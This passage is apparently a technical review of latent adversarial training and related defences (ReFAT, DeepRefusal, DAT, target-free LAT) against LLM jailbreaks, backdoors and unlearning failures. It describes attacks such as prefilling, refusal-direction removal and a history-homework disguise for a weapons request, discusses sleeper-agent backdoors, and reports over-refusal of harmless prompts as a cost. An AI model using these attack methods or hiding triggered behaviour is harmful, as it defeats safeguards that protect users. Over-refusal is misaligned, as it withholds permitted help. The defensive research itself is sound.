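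For their jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests, a second write harmful answers and a third write refusals. They began with refusal training without an adversary, which makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely. They then added an adversary that perturbs the token embeddings, and finally one that perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The "LAT" rows below therefore include both adversaries. They also compared against R2D2, a strong baseline that trains against GCG's token strings.

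The six attacks include prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Another is a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, and which the researchers combined with GCG. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, scored with StrongREJECT and averaged over three runs for the trained models. "Benign" is the share of harmless requests, written in the style of the harmful ones, that the model answered.

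| Model and training | MMLU | Benign | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 46.4 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Refusal training | 45.6 | 93.6 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| R2D2 | 44.1 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Embedding adversary | 44.8 | 94.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
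| Targeted LAT | 45.4 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 63.8 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Untargeted LAT | 63.6 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 61.3 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

With targeted LAT, no attack succeeded more than 7% of the time on either model. On Llama 2, targeted LAT matched or beat R2D2 under every attack except AutoPrompt, using a small fraction of the computation. MMLU scores fell by 1.0 points for Llama 2 and 2.5 points for Llama 3, and both models still answered nearly all the harmless requests.

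Most of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the embedding adversary. Adding it to refusal training cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 12.2% to 3.0%. Adding the hidden-layer adversary as well lowered the rate only to 2.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The hidden-layer adversary helped more clearly against GCG, where the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for the embedding adversary alone on Llama 3, so it is unclear how much of that model's improvement came from perturbing hidden layers.

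The exact rates also depend on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the LAT-trained Llama 3 was 3.3% according to StrongREJECT and 9.3% according to HarmBench's classifier. For prefilling against the LAT-trained Llama 2, the rates were 2.9% and 12.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also read the answers that StrongREJECT had counted as successes and judged that in some cases most were false positives. The methods compared similarly under both graders, so their ranking is more reliable than the individual percentages.

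The researchers also tried to jailbreak the LAT-trained Llama 3 by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but succeeded by disguising a request for weapon-making instructions as a question about history homework.

### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

On Llama 3, targeted LAT led to much lower attack success rates than untargeted LAT for prefilling (6.8% vs. 37.5%), GCG (0.9% vs. 7.6%) and PAIR (3.3% vs. 9.9%). Direct requests and many-shot attacks had a success rate of zero against both versions, and AutoPrompt had nearly equal success rates against the two. Untargeted LAT lowered the MMLU score by 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for targeted LAT.

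Untargeted LAT was even worse than refusal training without an adversary at defending against prefilling and GCG. This is probably because the untargeted adversary could succeed by making the model output gibberish. The model therefore got little training in refusing while its activations pushed it toward a real harmful answer, which is roughly the state a prefilling attack creates.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that a fixed target makes the adversary too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful answer, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and computer code, whereas the targeted adversary keeps pushing the model toward similar, directly compliant answers. Chen and colleagues report that an adversary without a target produced more varied harmful answers and made models more robust. Unlike the older untargeted adversary,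 theirs searches for several distinct changes in behaviour at once, so their result does not contradict the table.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to behave well when the trigger appears. Sheshadri and colleagues studied the harder case in which the developer knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They used five language models that other researchers had built for a competition. Each model normally refused harmful requests but answered them when the prompt contained a secret keyword.

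The researchers fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the LAT version, the adversary perturbed four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the researchers updated the weights to make it prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. The training data did not contain the keywords. In a second condition, the researchers added approximate triggers that a competition team had worked out.

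A separate model, trained to distinguish safe from unsafe answers, scored the results. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table shows averages over the five backdoors, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 2.2 | −9.3 |
| DPO | 4.0 | −6.3 |
| DPO with LAT | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| DPO, approximate triggers | 3.8 | −5.0 |
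| DPO with LAT, approximate triggers | 3.7 | 2.6 |

DPO alone barely weakened most of the backdoors, and for one keyword the score fell slightly, from −12.1 to −12.7. With LAT, the score for that keyword rose to 1.6. LAT without knowledge of the trigger worked far better than DPO with approximate triggers. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by slightly less than one point compared with DPO, though one run with approximate triggers lowered them by about two and a half.

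LAT removed most of the backdoors' effect, but not all of it. After LAT, the triggers lowered the score from 3.9 to 1.9 on average, compared with a fall from 2.2 to −9.3 in the original models.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully only when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training failed to remove this behaviour and could strengthen it.

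The experiment supports a narrower claim, because all five backdoors caused the same kind of behaviour, answering harmful requests, and Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary examples of it. A developer who suspects that a model is a sleeper agent may not know what it would do, and so would have no target to give the adversary. Casper and colleagues tested something closer to that situation, since they gave their adversary neither the trigger nor the response. Some of their runs strengthened the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

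### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to three existing unlearning methods, using an adversary to elicit the unwanted text.

The first method, "Who's Harry Potter", trains a model on versions of the Harry Potter books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones. The researchers strengthened it by also training Llama-2-7B-chat to predict the original text badly. GPT-4 rated the model's remaining knowledge of the books from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.53, compared with 0.042 after the strengthened method and 0.027 with LAT. LAT made a larger difference when the researchers tried harder to extract the knowledge. It lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the series, and from 0.038 to 0.012 when the questions were in Spanish. LAT also lowered the MMLU score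 from 45.6% to 43.9%.

The researchers used the other two methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign a low probability to texts on these subjects. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains it to map its activations for such texts to a fixed random vector while keeping its activations for other texts unchanged. The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25% on average.

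They also tested how easily the knowledge came back by training each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the unwanted text and recording its highest score. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Biology, retrained | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 59.9 | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
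| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 29.6 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 31.0 |

LAT improved unlearning in every case. With RMU, it reduced both scores to about chance. With gradient ascent, it also prevented most of the drop in the MMLU score.

Retraining brought back much of the knowledge, closing an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in those trained with it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. But both groups regained almost the same number of percentage points, on average 15.7 without LAT and 15.9 with it, so the LAT-trained models ended lower mainly because they had started lower.

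Two examples cannot teach a model enough biology to raise its score from 27% to 55%, so training with gradient ascent and LAT must have suppressed much of the model's biology knowledge rather than removed it. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT could remove the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, but acknowledge that their results do not yet confirm this.

### Changes to the refusal direction

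Examining a model's activations after training can also show what LAT does. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the standard Llama-2-7B-chat with a version trained against perturbed embeddings and one trained with LAT. For LAT, they used the untargeted recipe of Casper and colleagues, which perturbs only layer 4.

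For each model, the researchers recorded the difference in activations between a harmful and a harmless instruction for 100 pairs. They then applied singular value decomposition, which, like PCA, finds the directions that account for most of the variation. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, in which case each would account for only a small share of the variation.

LAT concentrated the variation in the first two directions, which accounted for about 74% of it (54% and 20%), compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% after training on perturbed embeddings. Most of the increase came from the second direction, which accounted for only about 5% in each of the other models.

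LAT had mixed effects on safety. Abbas and colleagues erased a refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The LAT-trained model resisted better than the others when the direction came from the standard model. When the direction came from each model's own activations, the LAT-trained model refused only 17% of requests, compared with 20% for the standard model and 38% for the one trained on perturbed embeddings. Only the 17% to 20% gap could be due to chance. LAT apparently gave the model a cleaner representation of refusal, which is easier to find and erase.

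This weakness matters mainly for models that can be downloaded. The experiment covers only one model and one training recipe. Targeted LAT perturbs several layers and trains explicitly on refusals, so it may change the representation differently.

### Later tests by other groups

LAT has since become a common baseline for new defences. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), for example, uses it as one and describes it as strengthening a model locally, around its refusal activations. Assogba and colleagues carried out the most detailed rerun of LAT, to compare it with their own defence based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained four chat models with LAT and tested them with 12 jailbreak methods, six that place the harmful request in a template and six that rewrite it.

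The table shows each score before and after LAT. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score in per cent, so higher is better. IFEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, such as using a required format. Fluency is a judge model's rating of how well the model writes when it responds to harmful requests.

| Model | Safety | IFEval | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
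| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The rerun confirms that LAT protects models against jailbreaks. Two of the four models became almost completely safe by this measure, and LAT made every model except Llama-3.1-8B safer than the new defence did at comparable utility. But the safest models were also the most damaged. Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its ability to follow instructions and often wrote badly in response to harmful requests. Its safety score of 99.8 is less impressive because StrongREJECT gives a garbled answer a low harmfulness score even if the model did not refuse.

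### Why reruns can cost more utility

Sheshadri and colleagues reported little or no loss of general performance, whereas Assogba and colleagues found severe losses. Part of the difference is due to the tests they used. On MMLU, three of the four models in the rerun lost less than 2 points, much like the models in the original experiments. The largest losses were on IFEval, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not use. MMLU only requires a model to choose one of four options, so a model can score well even if its written answers have become much worse. There is a hint of this in the original experiments, where LAT lowered Llama 2's score more on MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open-ended questions, than on MMLU. Its MT-Bench score fell from 63 to 59 out of 100.

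Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10 points on MMLU itself, which different tests cannot explain. A more likely cause is the treatment of benign data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained with a benign loss. Assogba and colleagues say they followed the original procedure, but the objective they give contains only harmful requests with their good and bad answers. If they did leave out the benign term, nothing in the training penalised the model for getting worse at ordinary tasks. In the toy case, the model could then have raised its bias toward refusal without limit.

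The perturbation radius may also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned it for each experiment, while Assogba and colleagues used the same radius and 500 training steps for all four models. A fixed radius allows a relatively stronger perturbation in a model whose activations have smaller norms. This could explain why identical settings nearly ruined Llama-3.1-8B but left Qwen2.5-7B almost intact and only moderately safer, though nobody has tested this.

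Merzouk and colleagues stopped their LAT run when the model's utility began to fall. Early stopping protects benchmark scores, but it may end the training before the model is as robust as it could be. Over-refusal is a separate problem. The LAT-trained models of Sheshadri and colleagues answered at least 96% of harmless requests, but those requests resembled harmful ones only in style, so the result may not carry over to harder tests such as OR-Bench.

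## Ways of choosing the perturbation

The choice of adversary determines which internal failures LAT trains a model to resist. In targeted LAT, the adversary perturbs hidden layers to make one prewritten harmful answer more likely. Other researchers perturb the input embeddings, remove the refusal direction, add random noise or push the activations in many directions at once. Each choice depends on an assumption about how jailbreaks affect a model internally, and the training may not help against jailbreaks that work differently.

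### Perturbing the input embeddings

A prompt enters the model as a list of token embeddings, so perturbing the embeddings is the closest continuous equivalent to rewording the prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against perturbed embeddings, which it calls continuous adversarial training (CAT), also protects a model from ordinary text attacks. Searching for these perturbations takes far less computation than GCG's search, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes ways to reduce it further.

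The adversary in CAT takes ten gradient steps to make the bad answer ỹ more likely. It can move each token's embedding by 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\log P(y) + \log P(\tilde{y}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

where y is a refusal and both probabilities apply under the perturbation. Targeted LAT uses −log(1 − P(ỹ)) as its second term. If P(ỹ) falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the LAT term falls by only 0.009, whereas log P(ỹ) falls by 2.3. CAT therefore keeps pushing down answers that are already unlikely, and Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to stop it from going too far. They had also tried the other term, but found no setting that made a model robust and kept it useful.

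A variant called CAPO needs no everyday conversations to keep the model useful. It minimises

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad m = \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{old}}(\tilde{y})}$$

The margin m measures how much more the new model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without an attack. With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2, and exceeding it increases the loss.

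Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them on 40 harmful behaviours. CAT made Gemma and Zephyr more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks. CAPO without perturbations did not make Gemma more robust, so the benefit did not come from the extra refusal training alone. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to perturbed embeddings and robustness to GCG, though the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only four models.

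Perturbing embeddings did not prevent the models from learning to treat a request's phrasing as a sign of harm. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, such as "Give instructions". When the researchers chatted with the trained models, the models often refused commands but answered polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. The clearest case was a model trained with R2D2, which refused to tell a story on command but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. MMLU can miss this problem because testers usually run it without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's turn.

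Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical reason why robustness might carry over from embeddings to text. They studied simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt. Their upper bound on the error under an input attack contains the fraction

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

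ε is the radius of the embedding perturbation, and the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. With two singular values of 1, the fraction falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 1. However, lowering the upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, and training with a different ε changes the singular values. The bound is also for linear regression, which is a very different task from deciding whether to refuse a request.

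Fu and Wang found that CAT can make a model's answers worse, as rated by a judge model that compared them with an older reference model's answers. CAT lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.1% to 77.1%. Adding a penalty for uneven singular values raised the win rate of the CAT-trained Vicuna-7B from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

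### Removing the refusal direction

If all jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, the trainer can suppress refusal directly instead of searching for a perturbation. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found evidence that jailbreaks work this way in three chat models. They measured the changes in activations caused by successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human writers. On average, the change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. When the researchers restored the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost stopped working.

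The training method ReFAT computes a new refusal direction every four steps by subtracting the mean activation on 32 harmless requests from the mean on 32 harmful ones. It then subtracts this direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful training examples, which moves the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one. The model is trained to refuse all the harmful examples.

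Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all the random vectors. This is a weak test, because in thousands of dimensions almost any vector chosen for a purpose would beat random ones. A comparison with perturbations found by PGD would have been more informative.

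The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack columns give success rates in per cent. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound risky, and its column gives the share that the model answered.

| Training | MT-Bench | XSTest | Direct | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 97.2 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| CAT | 6.94 | 96.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
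| Targeted LAT | 6.54 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 97.6 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

ReFAT has its largest advantage against removal of the refusal direction, the perturbation it trains on. Against prompt attacks, ReFAT does better under PAIR and the other methods do better under GCG. The comparison with LAT is uneven because Yu and colleagues tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training one on their own data. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, both attacks succeeded less often against ReFAT than against CAT.

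ReFAT fails when a request differs from those used to compute the direction. For example, some GCG prompts succeeded by pushing the model into Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests. If refusal depends on several directions, as later work indicates, removing only one during training would also leave the model untrained against other ways of suppressing refusal.

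Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove the refusal direction at random places. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed. It changes the activation h at layer ℓ and token t by

$$h' = h - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\, \langle h, r\rangle\, r$$

where r has length 1, and Q and M are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. On average, a quarter of the activations lose their refusal component. Because the removal also affects the tokens of the answer, the model has to rebuild its refusal at different depths and at different points in the text. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to a refusal.

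On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepRefusal lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks from 86.8% to 0.4%. It lowered the success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, from 87.1% to 0.2%, while targeted LAT lowered it to 49.2%. The GSM8K score fell by 3 points after DeepRefusal and by 15 after LAT. However, the MT-Bench score fell further after DeepRefusal, from 6.89 to 5.94, than after LAT, which left it at 6.52.

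The random removals and the harmful openings protect against different attacks. Without the openings, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and GCG 50%. With the openings but no removals, prefilling succeeded 3% of the time, but CodeAttack succeeded 46.7% of the time. The model refused more harmless test requests when the direction was removed more often, from 20% with no removals to 28.5% at a removal probability of 0.5 and 49.5% when the direction was always removed. Without its main signal of harm, the model probably has to rely on weaker ones, such as alarming words, which can also appear in harmless requests.

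How well the method works also depends on the model. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, 36.9% of harmful requests succeeded after the trained model's own refusal direction was removed.

Yu and colleagues update the direction during training, but Xie and colleagues found that updated directions were unstable. When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their trained Llama 3 models, the one trained with updated directions gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests, compared with 0.2% for the one trained with a fixed direction. Yet Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, had a rate of only 10.4% in its own evaluation. The two evaluations are hard to compare because Llama 3 without this adversarial training had a rate of 92.5% in one and 53.3% in the other.

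### Random noise at fragile layers

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) assumes the least about the direction of the perturbation, which is random, but it chooses which layer to perturb. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to one layer at a time and recorded where it turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They collected 4,862 such cases from eight models and used 60% of them for training. In LAPT, the model receives the same request with noise at the layer where it failed, and learns to produce its original safe answer.

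The researchers first adjust the noise δ to the activation h:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. The adjusted noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation, and therefore the same length. In LAPT, this large size compensates for the noise's random direction, because very little of a random vector lies along any particular direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a fixed direction is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length.

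Training lasts only 20 steps. The researchers then average the new weights with the original ones, choosing proportions that keep accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within five percentage points of the original. This procedure partly explains the stable scores on that test. On GSM8K, the largest loss was also five points.

Gu and colleagues measured how often noise at each model's most vulnerable layer and the layers next to it caused harmful answers before and after training. The average rate fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all six models, a different layer became the most vulnerable after training. Strengthening the known weak layers may therefore leave others that need the same treatment.

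These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks, which change activations in a much more specific way. Random perturbations also did worse than LAT in Casper and colleagues' image experiments.

### New prompts from a diffusion model

All these methods perturb the activations of a fixed list of requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that using a fixed list is a weakness. Adversarially trained models can withstand an elaborate GCG string and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. These rewordings may lie far outside the small region that the adversary searches around each training prompt.

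Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it cannot easily work backwards from an answer to a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere. They gave one such model, LLaDA, the beginning of a compliant answer and had it fill in prompts that might lead to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers. They then trained the model on these prompts with CAT, without limiting the length of the perturbations.

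The table shows attack success rates in per cent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt. "Diffusion" is an attack that uses new prompts generated by a diffusion model. Under "Any", a behaviour counts as a failure if at least one of five attacks, including repeated direct requests, succeeded. *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed embeddings with attacks on the text.

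| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Any | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| New prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The new prompts protected the model against the diffusion attack, and the perturbations protected it against Best-of-N. Only DAT, which uses both, did well against every attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate for any attack was 18% with DAT and 75% with MixAT. DAT did not solve over-refusal, as the Llama model answered no more of the XSTest requests than after CAT.

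DAT's lead comes from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts the same way DAT's training does. CAT did about as well against the other attacks. The main comparison also leaves out the past-tense and translated requests that motivated DAT, so it is unclear how much DAT helps with those.

Further tests support the idea that realistic variety helps. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 best prompts resisted 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 worst.

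Hu and colleagues also prove that DAT's training loss cannot differ too much from the loss on naturally occurring harmful prompts:

$$\lvert R_{\text{natural}} - R_{\text{diffusion}} \rvert \le 2Md$$

M is the largest possible size of the loss, and d is the average distance between the natural and generated prompts for the same answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 5 and d = 0.1, the losses can differ by at most 1. The proof assumes that d is small. If d is close to 1, the bound allows any difference, so its usefulness depends on how realistic the generated prompts are.

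### Target-free latent adversarial training

DAT varies the prompts but still pushes the model toward fixed harmful answers. Target-free LAT, by Chen and colleagues, uses simple prompts and varies the model's responses instead. Its adversary searches for many vectors that each change the model's internal state strongly and in a different way. This search requires neither a harmful answer nor a refusal direction.

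The adversary starts with K random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of length 1. It adds one of them, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activation of every token at an early layer s. It then measures how much the activations have changed at a later layer t, and averages this shift over N harmful prompts:

$$h'_s(x) = h_s(x) + \lambda v_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h'_t(x_i) - h_t(x_i)\big]$$

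In the main experiments, K was 64, N was 8, and s and t were layers 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues chose these layers because earlier research suggested that the first layers mostly encode meaning and that decisions about behaviour form later. Averaging the shifts across prompts favours vectors that have the same effect on different prompts. For example, if a vector shifts one prompt by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), its average shift is zero.

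The average shifts form the columns of a matrix C. The adversary adjusts the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\lVert C \rVert_* = \sum_j \sigma_j$$

Two shifts of length 1 show why this score rewards diversity. If they are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the score is 2. If both are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the score is about 1.41. The squared lengths add up to 2 in both cases, so an objective based on that total would not distinguish the two cases.

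For any two shifts of length 1 with cosine c, the score is

$$\sqrt{1 + c} + \sqrt{1 - c}$$

At a cosine of 0.5 the score is 1.93, so moderate overlap lowers the score only slightly. Two opposite shifts score 1.41, the same as two identical ones, even though opposite shifts might lead to quite different answers. The adversary can also raise the score by making the shifts larger. Two identical shifts of length 2 score 2.83, more than two perpendicular shifts of length 1.

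Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off between size and diversity when they tracked the effective rank of C, roughly the number of independent directions the shifts cover. It fell from 55 to 22 after the first step, then recovered to about 42. Meanwhile, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% to 67%, and those answers became more varied in meaning. Some vectors led to direct compliance, others to role-play, computer code or answers in another language. Although the objective has no term for harm, the method elicits harmful answers because the model normally refuses these prompts, so a large change in its state often means that it stops refusing.

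In the outer step, the model learns to refuse harmful prompts under all the vectors. It also receives harmless prompts with the same vectors added, and a KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model without the vectors. Sheshadri and colleagues left benign examples unperturbed. The new penalty directly trains the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests under attack, which nothing did in the toy case with the single refusal decision.

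### The comparison on three models

Chen and colleagues compared the method with targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT. The table's attack column shows the average StrongREJECT score over seven attacks, on a 0-to-100 scale, calculated from the published scores. Over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare written answers, and a score of 50 means the answers are as good as the original model's. The last column is the average accuracy on GSM8K and two question-answering benchmarks.

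| Model and training | Attacks | Over-refusal | AlpacaEval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 29.4 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 79.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 75.1 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7 | 46.9 | 74.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 18.1 | 48.2 | 75.3 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4 | 47.3 | 75.8 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 15.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 63.9 |
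| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4 | 46.3 | 61.9 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 61.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 62.3 |
| DAT | 6.3 | 27.4 | 47.8 | 63.0 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5 | 47.6 | 63.1 |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | 50.8 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 58.1 |
| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7 | 47.0 | 56.8 |
| ReFAT | 12.1 | 3.6 | 47.9 | 56.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 11.9 | 3.9 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| DAT | 10.9 | 3.3 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
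| Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 4.2 | 48.5 | 57.3 |

Target-free LAT had the lowest average attack score on every model. Much of the lead comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code. On Llama, it scored 8.3 against target-free LAT and about 19 against the other defences. Without CodeChameleon, target-free LAT's average on Llama is 3.5, compared with 4.2 for DAT. On Qwen and Mistral, target-free LAT's average is about half of DAT's even without CodeChameleon.

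The method still roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen and Llama, though the other defences raised them more. On Mistral, target-free LAT had the second-highest refusal rate, 4.2%, while DAT had the lowest, 3.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts. Such training probably helps on this benchmark whichever adversary a developer uses.

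DAT's lead over targeted LAT is much smaller here than in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, which included the diffusion attack. Similarly, ReFAT did best against removal of the refusal direction. Each defence looks strongest on attacks that resemble its own training, so the ranking depends partly on which attacks the researchers include.

### Diversity and the number of directions

To test whether diversity causes the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: without perturbations, with a single targeted perturbation, with 512 vectors, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The single perturbation helped somewhat, and the larger sets helped much more. The 64 dissimilar vectors made the model as robust as all 512. The model trained without perturbations fitted its training data fastest but was the most vulnerable, so quick progress on refusal examples does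 not indicate robustness.

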